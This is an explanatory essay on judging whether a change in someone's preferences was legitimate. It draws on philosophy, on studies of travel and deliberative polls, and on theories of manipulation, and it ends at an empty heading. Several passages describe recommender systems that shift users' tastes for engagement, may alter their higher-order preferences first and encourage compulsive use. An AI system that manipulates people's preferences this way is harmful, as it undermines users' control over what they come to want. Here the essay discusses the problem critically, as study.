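# Judging whether a change in someone's preferences was legitimate

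## What is judged when a preference changes

A person's preference changes when they come to rank one option above another, having previously ranked it lower or had no opinion. Everyone goes through many such changes. People move abroad and acquire new tastes, a convert gives up drink, and a recruit decides that the regiment matters more than his family. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have mostly wanted to explain such changes or build them into models of choice. Someone judging a particular change must instead decide whether it was all right for this person to come to want this, in this way.

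A change in someone's preferences can be judged by its process or by its result. The change is legitimate if it came about in an acceptable way, whether or not the new preference is a good one. A process test looks at how the preference arose: who did what to whom, with what knowledge and what chance of refusing. A result test looks at whether the new preference is good, or good for the person who now has it. The two tests can give different results. A husband who threatens to take the children away until his wife no longer wants cigarettes has produced a healthier preference by an unacceptable method. A man who takes up climbing alone after reading the accident statistics, talking to climbers and trying a season on the ropes has formed his preference in a way few people would fault, but his sister may still think he has made a terrible mistake.

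Much of the standard theory of choice leaves no room for either test. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that expected utility theory, in which a rational agent picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value, does not specify which preferences are acceptable. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) similarly objects that frameworks that record only what people prefer tend to treat any change as equally valid, because they leave out the details that would justify some changes and not others. An old philosophical position underlies this approach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), followers of David Hume hold that a preference can be irrational only if it is inconsistent with others or rests on a false belief. But even a strict Humean, who thinks that no basic preference is more rational than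 another, can object to the way somebody instilled one.

### Preferences and values

A preference is a ranking of one option above another, whatever produces the ranking. Someone who wants an evening of jazz more than an evening of folk has a preference in this sense, but liking jazz is not enough. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices instead, without mentioning mental states. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) counts any mental process, conscious or not, that makes someone like or dislike a thing. The ranking definition is the most useful of the three for judging a change. A smoker frightened by threats may stop smoking while wanting a cigarette as much as ever. Her behaviour has changed, but, threats aside, she still ranks smoking above not smoking.

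A value is a lasting standard by which a person ranks many options, such as honesty or ambition. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) arranges what people want in four layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and long-term commitments of identity to abstract values. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) gives wanting blue Skittles over red ones as an example of a shallow preference, and wanting to be just as an example of a deep value. Losing a taste for blue sweets would not ordinarily make someone a different person, but ceasing to care about justice might, and it would also change how they rank many options. Changes of value therefore call for more scrutiny than changes of taste.

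People also have preferences about which preferences to have, called higher-order preferences. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, give the example of a guilty pleasure, such as a film that someone enjoys but wishes they didn't. One of them also dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so as not to miss out on dishes that contain them. Franklin and colleagues stress that such wishes can concern how a preference changes as well as what it becomes. For example, someone may want to enjoy exercise but not want to be hypnotized into enjoying it.

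Before asking whether a change was legitimate, it is worth checking that the preference really changed, because preferences fluctuate a good deal by themselves. Kanwal and Tran collect evidence that hunger and arousal alter how people weigh risks, that people favour a medical treatment when the doctor describes the odds as survival rather than death, and that people tend to think better of an option after choosing it, most of all when they had no firm view to begin with. Time alone can also reverse a ranking. Someone may prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, yet prefer two apples in fifty-one days to one in fifty. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a paper on training AI systems from people's moral judgments, says that a drift in someone's answers may show a considered view forming or may be inconsistency, and that one has to know the mechanism behind the drift to tell which.

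### When only the beliefs have moved

Many preferences change even though what the person cares about stays the same. Suppose a diner values a meal at 10, food poisoning at minus 20, and a safe alternative dish at 5. If she puts the risk of food poisoning from the meal at 10%, the meal is worth 10 minus a tenth of 20, or 8, so she orders it. Then she hears of an outbreak and raises her estimate of the risk to 60%. The meal is now worth 10 minus 12, or minus 2, so she orders the safe dish. Her ranking reverses when the risk passes 25%, where both dishes are worth 5.

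| | Enjoyment of the meal | Cost of illness | Risk | Worth of the meal | Safe dish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10 | 20 | 10% | 8 | 5 |
| After news of the outbreak | 10 | 20 | 60% | −2 | 5 |
| After a change of taste | 4 | 20 | 10% | 2 | 5 |

This is a belief-driven change: the preference shifts because the person's picture of the facts shifted, while what she cares about stayed the same. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave the idea a formal shape in 1977, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. Each complete way things might go has a fixed worth. Here, eating and staying well is worth 10, eating and falling ill is worth minus 10, and the safe dish is worth 5. The worth of an option is the average over the ways it might turn out, weighted by their probabilities, so the meal first scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8 and later 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−10) = −2. Only the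 weights have moved. (Jeffrey's own model covers the simpler case in which the diner becomes certain of something; a shift from 10% to 60% needs a more general rule for revising probabilities.)

In the last row of the table, the diner's taste has changed rather than her beliefs. The risk is still 10%, but the dish that used to delight her now gives her only 4, so she no longer orders it. A waiter who watches what she orders will see the same switch in both cases. We can tell them apart by asking what she would order if the risk went back to 10%. The diner who changed her beliefs would return to the meal, while the diner who changed her taste would refuse it even at no risk. A change in the 20 would also count as a change in what she cares about. If she stopped minding illness much and the 20 fell to 5, the meal would be worth 7 at a 60% risk and she would eat it.

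Information can cause either kind of change, so the two are easy to confuse. If the news report includes photographs, the diner may still find the dish disgusting years after the outbreak has ended. Learning of the outbreak explains why she first stopped ordering the dish, but not why she still won't eat it when she knows it is safe. A belief-driven change can also be illegitimate, for example if a rival restaurant invented the outbreak.

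In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued for something close to the view that every change of preference is of this kind. They thought addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of advertising could all result from stable preferences responding to new information, prices and incomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several reasons for doubt. Appetites change with blood sugar, hormones and age. Most people remember caring about things that no longer interest them. Self-restraint and the refining of one's taste are also hard to make sense of if taste never changes. A theorist can always postulate a deeper preference that stayed the same, such as a wish for pleasure, but this gives a judge little information about a person who used to love folk music and now loves jazz.

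### Compared with what

An influence's effect on a person's preferences is the difference between those preferences and a baseline, which is how they would have developed without the influence. Suppose a listener's liking for jazz, on a scale of ten, goes from 2 to 8 during a year on a music service. If her friends would have brought her to 6 anyway, the service accounts for two of the six points. If she would have drifted down to 1, it accounts for seven. Another listener may stay at 5 all year when she would have reached 8 without the service, so the service has held her back by three points even though her liking is the same in January and December.

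In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried to make baselines usable for recommender systems, the software that picks what each user of a platform sees. They proposed two baselines. The cruder one is the user's initial preferences, with every departure from them flagged. This flags too much, because people change their minds all the time. The other is an estimate of "natural preference shifts", the way a user's tastes would move with no recommender, which they approximate with one that shows items at random. In their simulation, the random feed left users' tastes fairly spread out but drifting towards one side, while a recommender trained for long-term engagement concentrated them at a single point on the other. To measure the difference, they score the items a user actually picked by the user's current tastes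 and by the tastes the user would have had. A track that scores 8 by a listener's current tastes and 3 by the tastes she would have had contributes a gap of 5.

Carroll and colleagues treat a large gap only as a reason to look closer, and they expect the method to penalise some harmless systems. Ashton and Franklin go further, pointing out that some users are glad of a shift the recommender caused. If a cookery channel gets the mushroom-hater to enjoy mushrooms, he will be far from his baseline and delighted. A baseline measures how much an influence changed someone's preferences, but judging whether the influence was acceptable requires other means.

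### Why neither the old self nor the new one can settle it

The obvious way to judge a change in someone's preferences is to ask the person, but the answer depends on whether they judge by their old preferences or their new ones. Suppose a woman used to rate an evening of folk music at 6 and an evening of jazz at 2, and now rates folk at 3 and jazz at 8. Replacing folk with jazz makes her life worse by 4 an evening on her old ratings and better by 5 on her new ones. Someone who judges by the old preferences will usually condemn a change, and someone who judges by the new ones will usually approve it, because each set of preferences ranks its own favourites highest.

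Fekete (2026), in *Yes, we can! But should we?*, considers this problem for a hypothetical technology that could steer brain activity finely enough to reshape experience. A person asks to be rid of anxiety and afterwards no longer values the caution it supplied. If the earlier self had an absolute veto, people could not undergo transformations they deliberately seek. If the later self's judgment were decisive, almost any intervention would look like a success, including one that left the person perfectly content but indifferent to everything they once held dear. Fekete writes that this contentment is part of the outcome and "not an independent audit of it". Better prediction would not help, because even an accurate forecast of both selves' judgments leaves open which should count.

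Averaging the woman's two verdicts does not work either. The average is a gain of half a point an evening, but anyone who wanted a better score could get it by making her more fanatical, for example by raising her love of jazz from 8 to 10. A neutral outsider is also hard to find, since outsiders have tastes of their own. A friend who loves jazz will naturally think her taste has improved.

The earlier and later selves do not always disagree. The mushroom-hater would welcome his own conversion in advance, and many addicts detest the craving they have acquired. In these cases, a higher-order preference gives the judge some basis for a decision. But higher-order preferences can also be influenced. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender might change users' higher-order preferences first and then change their ordinary ones with their approval. The same disagreement would then arise over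 the higher-order preferences.

A preference change caused by new beliefs avoids these problems. When the diner's estimate of the risk rises from 10% to 60%, the values of 10, 20 and 5 stay the same, so the diner's earlier self would have made the same choice given the same news. The earlier and later selves share a standard, and we only need to check whether the news was true. If the value of 10 itself changes, they no longer share a standard for judging the change.

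### Three people who come to love jazz

One response is to judge the change by how it happened rather than by whether it was an improvement. Nora Ammann opened a series of essays on "the value change problem" by arguing in *Premise one* (2023) that human values are malleable. In the next essay, she considers which value changes are legitimate. She borrows the term "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it concerns procedures. For example, a voter who thinks the new mayor is unfit for the job can still accept that he won the election fairly.

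Her argument rests on comparing people who come to love the same thing in different ways. Jazz bores Daniel so much that he falls asleep at a concert a friend has taken him to. But he suspects it has something he can't yet hear, which makes him a case of what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls aspiration. He spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts until he loves jazz as his friend does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and mind-altering drugs to make its members love it. She comes to love jazz too.

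Most people will find a lot wrong with Elsa's change but nothing wrong with Daniel's. Both now love jazz, so the objection must be to how Elsa's preference changed, which is why Ammann locates legitimacy in the process. The comparison shows that process matters even when nobody objects to the result. But because jazz is harmless, it doesn't show that results never matter. Someone who cultivated a taste for cruelty as patiently as Daniel cultivated his taste for jazz would have changed legitimately, but for the worse.

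Ammann provisionally proposes judging the process by how self-directed it is. A change is more legitimate the more the person directs it and the more they remain able to slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel chose to begin and could have given up after any concert. Elsa may have gone freely to her first meetings, but the cult's methods then wore away her ability to leave, so a free beginning is not enough. Ammann allows for grey areas between legitimate and illegitimate changes.

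The criterion handles some cases badly. A child who grows up among her parents' jazz records doesn't direct the change in her tastes and cannot move out, yet hardly anyone would call her love of jazz illegitimate. Ammann herself wants to test the idea on parenting and education. Another hard case is a drinker who checks into a clinic that will not release him for a month, because he knows he would otherwise walk out on the third day. He directs the change by giving up the power to stop it, so he meets one half of the criterion by failing the other. Ammann accepts that insisting on legitimacy will sometimes mean forgoing a change for the better. She would refuse to press a button that made everyone on earth peaceful, unless the process somehow left people able to back out.

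Her third case is Finley, who has no particular attitude to jazz until a recommender system starts showing them videos about its joys. A few weeks later, Finley is obsessed, goes to concerts and reads books about jazz. Finley had no idea beforehand that jazz was worth pursuing and did not go looking for it. The company's commercial interests shaped the selection of videos more than any wish to broaden Finley's horizons did, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use, which weakens a person's ability to reflect and change course. But nobody drugged Finley or cut them off from their friends. Finley could close the app, and went to the concerts on their own initiative.

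Finley had little part in directing the change but could perhaps have stopped it quite easily, and the criterion includes no rule for weighing one against the other. It would help to know whether Finley ever tried to cut down and failed, or would have found jazz anyway through a friend. Even then, someone would have to decide whether an unsought enthusiasm that a company profits from is more like Daniel's or more like Elsa's. Judging a case like Finley's requires asking what information and experience contributed, whether the influence was manipulative, whether it was closer to teaching or to indoctrination, how the preference fits into the person's history, whether the person consented beforehand or approved afterwards, and whether they are better off.

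## Checking what information and experience did

Finley came to love jazz after a recommender system had shown them several weeks of videos about it. One way to judge the change is to ask whether Finley would still want the jazz if they knew everything relevant, including how the company picked the videos, how much the concerts cost, how much sleep Finley loses to them, and what else Finley could have done on those evenings. The new preference looks sound if they would, and looks like a mistake if they would go back to being indifferent. By this test, a change in someone's preferences is an improvement if it moves them toward what they would want with full information.

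The test is appealing because people often want things due to a mistaken belief. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Ignorance can also keep people from wanting something they would love, such as pineapple if they have never tasted it. Philosophers since Henry Sidgwick in the nineteenth century have therefore tried to define what is good for a person by what that person would want if they knew enough. Theories that require all the relevant knowledge are called full-information accounts.

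This test checks only the result of a change, so a change can pass it without being legitimate. If the dish that the rival restaurant falsely linked to an outbreak really had gone off, unknown to anyone, the lie would have brought the diner closer to what she would want with full information, but the rival would still have changed her preference by lying.

### Brandt's procedure

Richard Brandt gave the idea its most practical form in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called his procedure "cognitive psychotherapy", although it needs no therapist. As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, it starts with something a person wants for its own sake, leaving aside any further consequences. The person then repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the moments when they bear on the desire. The procedure excludes words of praise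 and blame, rewards, punishments, artificially induced moods such as relaxation, and pressure from anyone the person looks up to, because Brandt wanted only facts and logic to affect the desire. He counts a desire as rational if it survives this process and irrational if it fades.

The repetition matters because people can know a fact without it making any difference to them. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a critical chapter on the theory, describes a 20-year-old who knows that at 60 he will be terrified of dying from lung cancer, but feels that 60 is too far away to worry about. Telling him again that smoking causes cancer would teach him nothing new, but picturing the ward and the diagnosis every time he reaches for a cigarette might still weaken his desire to smoke.

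Judging a change of preference this way requires putting both the old preference and the new one through the procedure. Suppose a woman wanted to be a surgeon because her parents sneered at every other profession, and now she wants to teach. If dwelling on what surgeons and teachers do all day would end her desire to be a surgeon but not her desire to teach, she has changed for the better. But often both preferences would survive. Someone who has moved from folk music to jazz could think about the facts of each for a year and find that neither liking had weakened, in which case the procedure doesn't rank them.

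Sennett's most damaging objection concerns desires that no amount of thinking will change. A compulsive eater may understand the danger perfectly and go on eating. An alcoholic may have lost his job, family and friends and still want a drink as much as before. These desires are rational by Brandt's definition, and Brandt accepted that some desires learned firmly enough in early life would resist extinction and so qualify. This is a serious flaw when judging influence, because the more thoroughly a cult had conditioned its members, the more reliably their new devotion would survive exposure to the facts and so count as rational.

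As a partial repair, Sennett suggests that surviving exposure to the facts should not be enough to make a desire rational. A desire would be rational only if the facts would create or strengthen it, irrational if they would dissolve it, and neither if they would leave it untouched. The alcoholic's craving would then be neither rational nor irrational. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* goes further and questions whether the procedure has much to do with rationality, since it distinguishes psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones.

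Allan Gibbard raised a different difficulty in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). Vivid awareness can itself distort what people want. A man who enjoys dining with friends might stop wanting to if he kept picturing, in accurate detail, what was happening in their stomachs. An official might stay honest only because he never lets himself dwell on what a bribe would buy. If he imagined the house by the sea often and vividly enough, he would take the money. Both men would be responding to facts, but it is hard to believe that either change would correct an error.

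Sobel's explanation of why information matters helps with the diner. Someone who wants a thing under a false impression in a sense wants something they have imagined instead. Information counts because it shows people what an option would really be like. The diner learns nothing about what an evening with friends is like by thinking about digestion, so those thoughts give no reason to correct his preference. The official is a harder case, because his picture of the house accurately shows what the bribe would bring him. One could require him to picture the people he would cheat just as vividly, but he might still prefer the bribe. A defender of Brandt might also say that the bribe would be good for the official but still wrong. That may be so, but then a judge could not use this test to find out whether someone had corrupted him.

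### Railton's adviser

In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton avoids some of these troubles by changing the question. He imagines a person, A, and an improved version, A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances and makes no mistakes in reasoning. A+'s wants for himself are of little use. For example, he wants no further information because he has it all, but A may badly need some. So Railton asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual position.

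Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves the comfort of a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but cannot tell from how he feels, and milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this. He also knows how unappetising Lonnie finds clear fluids and how quickly they would help, even with his homesickness, so he would want Lonnie to want them. Railton concludes that a person's actual wants can approximate what is best for them more or less closely. If Lonnie came to crave water instead of milk, his wants would be closer to what is best for him, whatever caused the change.

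An adviser of this kind can disapprove of a desire even if thinking would never remove it. The compulsive eater's fully informed self could know that learning more facts won't remove the craving and still wish that the eater didn't have it. The adviser can also know all about digestion and still recommend dinner with friends, because the person eating won't be thinking about digestion. And because the adviser knows which new tastes a person can acquire, he can approve of a change that the person does not yet want.

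We cannot consult A+. Railton admits in a footnote that giving people the knowledge they need to discover their true interests may alter the psychology we are trying to measure, and that even asking people to reflect on their preferences tends to change their answers. If a judge gives Finley a complete dossier on jazz, addiction and the music business, reading it will change Finley before the judge can ask any questions.

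### Whether anyone could know enough

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati objects that a person may have no reason to care what the adviser wants. For example, a woman might freely point out her friends' faults. Her adviser must be able to empathize with them to grasp how much this hurts them. If the woman herself lacks that capacity, she will not care what her kinder double wants. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's argument, compares her to someone who hates chocolate and hears that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to order the chocolate pie. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that people are already motivated by ideals of what sort of person to be. This answers Rosati's objection only if the tactless woman would like to be kinder, because then her adviser's wishes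 reflect something she already wants.

Rosati's other objection is that no such adviser could exist. Comparing ice creams is easy because eating the liquorice doesn't stop someone from appreciating the peach. But a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness each cultivate or stifle certain sensibilities, and to appreciate either from the inside, one must already be a certain sort of person. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would be so changeable that he would have no settled character from which to prefer one.

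Sobel had reached a similar conclusion in 1994, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*. His best-known example is a first kiss. To compare all the first kisses a person might have, an adviser must know what each would be like, but after a few he can no longer experience one as somebody who has never kissed anyone. Sobel thought that amnesia would not solve this problem, as crazy88 and a co-author explain in a 2013 essay on these objections. Even if the adviser forgot each possible life before living the next and got all the memories back at the end, suddenly remembering a life from a quite different point of view might be nothing like having lived it, and the shock of so many returning memories might drive him mad. An adviser used to perfection might also see the limited creature he once was much as we might see ourselves after severe brain damage, and decide that it would be better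 off dead. A person also changes over the years, so the fully informed versions of her at 20 and at 50 might give conflicting advice.

In reply, the same essay proposes a parliament of informed selves, each extrapolated from a different starting time or along a different path, who vote and bargain over what to recommend. No member has to live every life, so nobody needs amnesia, and voting gives a way to settle conflicts. But then no member can compare all the lives first-hand, and the result depends on who the members are. If a woman has left a convent, a parliament full of nuns would condemn the change, while one full of laywomen would approve it. *Against utilitarianism*, an online reconstruction of Sobel's argument, makes the simpler point that the argument assumes an adviser who must never err. If we allow mistakes, as we do with every real adviser, most of the difficulties are reasons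 for caution and don't show that the comparison is impossible.

The most useful reply for someone judging an actual change is to require less than full information. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts that require a person to know everything about her options, and that Rosati might accept an account that required only what the person is capable of knowing. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, likewise gives up "ideal" preferences, which would need complete information and unlimited mental powers, and defends "informed" ones, which people can form from accurate information and careful thought. He accepts that how much a person has to know may vary with the person and the choice. Despite his objections to full information, Sobel still thought in 2009 that some informed-desire account was the most plausible one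 available.

If the standard requires only "enough" information, someone has to decide how much is enough, and two honest judges may disagree. But this weaker standard replaces an impossible question with ones a judge can often answer: which relevant facts was this person missing or mistaken about, and would the new preference survive if she learned them? For the woman and her sweetheart, a few months of living together might provide enough information.

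### Steering with true facts

Selective reporting can influence a person who has enough information but not all of it, and someone else usually decides what reaches her. Full information would prevent this, because nothing would be left out. Suppose a woman is thinking of moving to a small island. Six things about it matter to her, and the table scores each by how much it matters.

| True fact about the island | Weight to her |
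|---|---|
| The sea is outside the door | +4 |
| The rent is low | +3 |
| The neighbours are friendly | +2 |
| There is no cinema | −1 |
| The winters are stormy | −4 |
| The hospital is two hours away by ferry | −5 |

The facts add up to minus 1, so if she knew all of them she would narrowly decide to stay. An estate agent mentions only the first three, which add up to plus 9. Her brother, who wants her to stay, mentions only the last three, which add up to minus 10, and neither of them says anything false.

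Order has a similar effect on anyone who stops before the end. If she reads only four lines of the table, her total is plus 8 when she starts from the top and minus 8 when she starts from the bottom. Sobel remarks that even a fair test of someone's favourite ice cream has to vary the order of the flavours and clean the palate between them. Emphasis can change the result even when nothing is left out. If a beautiful photograph raises the weight of the sea from 4 to 7, the full list totals plus 2 and she moves. It is hard to say whether the photograph misled her or helped her appreciate what living by the sea is like, because there is no neutral degree of vividness to compare it with. Brandt banned praise, prestige and reward from his procedure, but whoever ran it would still choose which facts to repeat, how vividly and when.

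A wary listener can partly protect herself. If she knows that the agent earns a commission, she can take his silence about hospitals as a bad sign. But even a perfectly rational listener who knows exactly what the speaker is doing can be steered. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) shows this with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Three defendants in ten are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. If the prosecutor investigated fully, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. Instead, he chooses an investigation that produces an incriminating report on every guilty defendant and on three in seven innocent ones. The incriminating reports then cover the 30% of defendants who are guilty and another 30% who are innocent. The judge knows how the investigation works and calculates that a defendant with such a report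 is guilty with a probability of exactly one half, which is enough to convict. By choosing what to investigate, the prosecutor gets 60% of defendants convicted without lying.

So when someone's preference changes after they learn true information, it is worth asking who selected the information and what an informed opponent would have added. If the woman would have moved to the island even after hearing about the ferry, the agent's silence did not produce her preference, though he may still have treated her badly. If hearing about the ferry would have stopped her, her new preference depends on what he left out. The same check applies to a school syllabus or a chatbot's answer, where the learner rarely sees what was left out.

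### Learning by trying

Some facts are hard to pass on in words. John Stuart Mill relied on this in *Utilitarianism* (1861), where he proposed to settle which of two pleasures is better by asking people who know both. If all or almost all of them prefer one, apart from any feeling of moral obligation, it is the more valuable. Later philosophers call this the competent judges test. It favours Daniel's view of jazz over that of someone who has never listened properly and knows it only as noise, because Daniel has known it both as a noise that sent him to sleep and as music he loves.

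The test is reliable only if the judges are well chosen. Suppose a hundred people take up jazz as patiently as Daniel did, and thirty come to love it while seventy give up. Asking the audience at a jazz club would produce unanimous approval, because the seventy who gave up wouldn't be there. Their verdict counts too, since they also tried it. Likewise, a competent judge of a religious order or a regiment is as likely to be someone who left as someone who stayed.

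The problem is deeper when the experience changes the person judging it. A heroin user has known life with and without the drug, and may well prefer life with it. Mill noticed that people sometimes abandon higher pleasures for lower ones, and argued that by then they have lost the capacity for the higher ones. That may be true of the heroin user, but a jazz lover could say the same of anyone who tires of jazz. To discount someone's preference fairly, one needs evidence of lost capacity other than the preference itself, such as a failing memory or an inability to enjoy things the person still says they want to enjoy.

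Experience may not produce a stable preference. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist imagines a man considering marriage who knows that he will prefer being single if he marries and prefer being married if he stays single. Either way, he will learn more about the life he chose. If he turns against marriage a year after the wedding, a friend cannot conclude that he has discovered the truth about it, since he would have come to prefer marriage had he spent that year single.

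The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that no preparation is enough for some of life's largest choices. Tasting durian for the first time teaches people something they could not have learned from a description, but otherwise changes them little. Other experiences also change what a person cares about. Her example is the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have done it say they love it and would never go back, but they are judging it as vampires, and you cannot know what it would be like for you or what you would want afterward. She argues that having a first child is similar. People cannot decide in the usual way, by imagining what it would be like and whether they would like it, because they lack the experience they would need to imagine it and because it will change what they like.

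Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, replied that such a person can still choose rationally if she treats her future values as one more uncertainty. Say she values her present childless life at 4, and thinks there is a 70% chance that she would value parenthood at 10 and a 30% chance that she would value it at minus 6. The expected value of parenthood is then 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 6, or 5.2, which is more than 4, so she should have a child. The probabilities can come from what other parents report. Paul thinks deciding this way means setting aside one's own point of view in favour of statistics about strangers, and suggests that people might instead choose such an experience to discover who they will become. Pettigrew's calculation also works only if the 4 she assigns now and the 10 she might assign as a parent are on the same scale.

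If Paul is right, no parent could have foreseen their new devotion, so it would be unfair to fault it on that ground. There may be no answer to what the parent would have wanted beforehand with full knowledge. But many facts about a transformative experience can be known in advance. Saying that nobody knows what the army or an operation is like until afterward does not excuse a recruiter who hides the length of service or a clinic that hides the rate of complications.

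### What travel and balanced briefings do

Whether experience broadens the mind is partly an empirical question, and travel is a good way to study it. Most comparisons of travellers with non-travellers can't answer it, because the two groups differed before anybody left home. Pakistan, however, used a lottery to allocate visas for the Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca. For *Estimating the Impact of the Hajj* (2009), David Clingingsmith, Asim Khwaja and Michael Kremer surveyed 1,605 applicants for the 2006 Hajj some months after the pilgrims had come home. The unsuccessful applicants are the baseline, because they wanted the trip just as much and only chance kept them from going.

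Pilgrims were 22% more likely than the others to say that people of different religions are equal, and 11% more likely to say that they can live in harmony by compromising. They viewed women's education and employment more favourably. They prayed more and were nearly twice as likely to fast outside the obligatory month, but relied less on local customs such as amulets. Clingingsmith and colleagues think that meeting Muslims from all over the world explains these changes better than pilgrims' new social standing at home.

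New beliefs seem to explain some of the change. The pilgrims came back knowing more about the diversity of Muslim life, though not more about formal doctrine, and praying beside women from Indonesia and Nigeria teaches a person something about how other Muslims live. The extra fasting is harder to explain by new facts, and suggests that a commitment they already had grew stronger. Survey answers can't settle whether their belief in equality is a factual belief or a value. Everyone in the study had asked to go, so the results show only how the pilgrimage affects volunteers.

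No such lottery decides which students go abroad. Julia Zimmermann and Franz Neyer, in *Do We Become a Different Person When Hitting the Road?* (2013), followed 527 German university students who spent a semester or a year abroad and 607 who stayed at home. The travellers were more extraverted at the start, so Zimmermann and Neyer adjusted for initial differences. Over the year the travellers still gained more in openness to experience and agreeableness, and became less neurotic, by modest amounts. The new international friendships they made largely accounted for the changes. These are personality traits rather than beliefs or values, though a person who grows more open will probably come to want different things. Because the students weren't randomly assigned, those who went may also have been about to change anyway.

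Calvert Jones dealt with self-selection differently in *Exploring the Microfoundations of International Community* (2014), by comparing American students just back from a semester abroad with others about to leave, since both groups had chosen to go. Among the 571 students she surveyed, the semester had apparently changed beliefs about foreigners but not loyalties. Those who had returned saw other countries as less of a threat, but felt no stronger sense of belonging to an international community.

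Deliberative polls test how balanced information affects people's views. Organisers gather a random sample of citizens, give them briefing papers vetted by advocates of opposing views, and let them argue in moderated groups and question experts. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), by James Fishkin, Alice Siu and colleagues, reports one of the largest of these polls, which brought more than 500 American voters to Texas for a long weekend in 2019. A control group answered the same questions without attending. Among Republicans who attended, support for cutting the number of refugees fell from 66% to 34%, and support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the country legally fell from 79% to 40%. Democrats and Republicans also grew considerably warmer toward each other.

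These are preferences about policy, and they could have shifted for either reason. A Republican who learns how strictly officials vet refugees may want more of them admitted without any change in what he cares about. One who has spent three days talking with an immigrant may have come to care more about immigrants. An earlier poll, held in Manchester in 1994, is easier to interpret because one of its questions was about a matter of fact. The proportion of its 301 participants who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57% to 38%. This change of belief could lead someone to prefer shorter sentences without minding crime any less.

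Fishkin and a partly different group of colleagues followed up with the American participants about a year later. They reported in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024) that the participants differed from the control group in both how they intended to vote and how they voted. The researchers suggest that the weekend made participants more engaged with politics, so they kept following it after they got home. If so, the briefing papers supplied only some of the information behind those votes, and nobody checked the rest for balance.

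## Checking whether the influence was manipulative

Many people would say the estate agent who kept quiet about the distant hospital manipulated his client. Philosophers mostly agree that manipulation is a kind of influence distinct from coercion and rational persuasion, and that the word usually expresses disapproval. They disagree about what else makes an influence manipulative.

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised by Robert Noggle in March 2026) starts with an example. Irving wants Tonya to change her plans but has run out of arguments. He might charm her, exaggerate, make her feel guilty, warn her that her friends will reject her, nag, threaten to sulk, or make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his. People commonly call all of these tactics manipulation, but it is hard to say what they have in common.

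Some of these tactics may at first change only what Tonya does. A boy who smokes so that his friends stop jeering may crave cigarettes a year later, and anyone judging that craving has to consider both the jeering that got him to start and the nicotine that caused the craving. Other tactics change only the situation. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, gives the example of a party that wins by redrawing electoral districts. This may also be manipulation, but it doesn't change the voters' preferences.

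### Influence that goes unnoticed

If manipulation had to bypass a person's reasoning completely, Irving's tactics would not count, because they all leave Tonya thinking about what to do. A subliminal message that made people buy a drink without thinking about it would clearly count, but subliminal advertising and hypnosis are much less powerful than their popular image suggests.

In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed a less demanding definition, which says that manipulation is hidden influence that the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This fits the estate agent, whose client had no way of noticing what he left out. It also explains why manipulation seems to threaten people's control over their own lives, since nobody can weigh up an influence they don't know about. However, it leaves out nagging, which is obvious, and guilt trips,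 whose targets often know what the other person is after.

Radim Belohrad suggests that the manipulator hides his intention rather than the influence. Iago, in Shakespeare's *Othello*, openly gives Othello advice while pretending to be his friend. But a teenager nagging for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor its purpose. Gregory Whitfield requires only that manipulators be able to plausibly deny their intentions, but the teenager can't do that either.

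A definition of manipulation that covers every influence that isn't rational is too broad. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs may put someone off smoking without telling them anything new, and few people would call the pictures manipulative. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, describes a man who wears cologne on a date, hoping the other person will feel attracted to him without reflecting on whether they should. Todd thinks this may be acceptable because people who agree to a date know to expect such tactics.

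Secrecy is still useful evidence. Dowding and Oprea, who write about manipulation in politics and public policy, propose a "hypothetical disclosure test" to measure how manipulative an influence is. One way to use the idea is to imagine that the influencer had explained what they were doing. If the agent had said "I'm not mentioning the hospital because it would put you off", the omission would not have worked. But a nagging child could announce the whole plan and still get the ice cream, so this check detects only some manipulation.

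### Bad reasons and misplaced feelings

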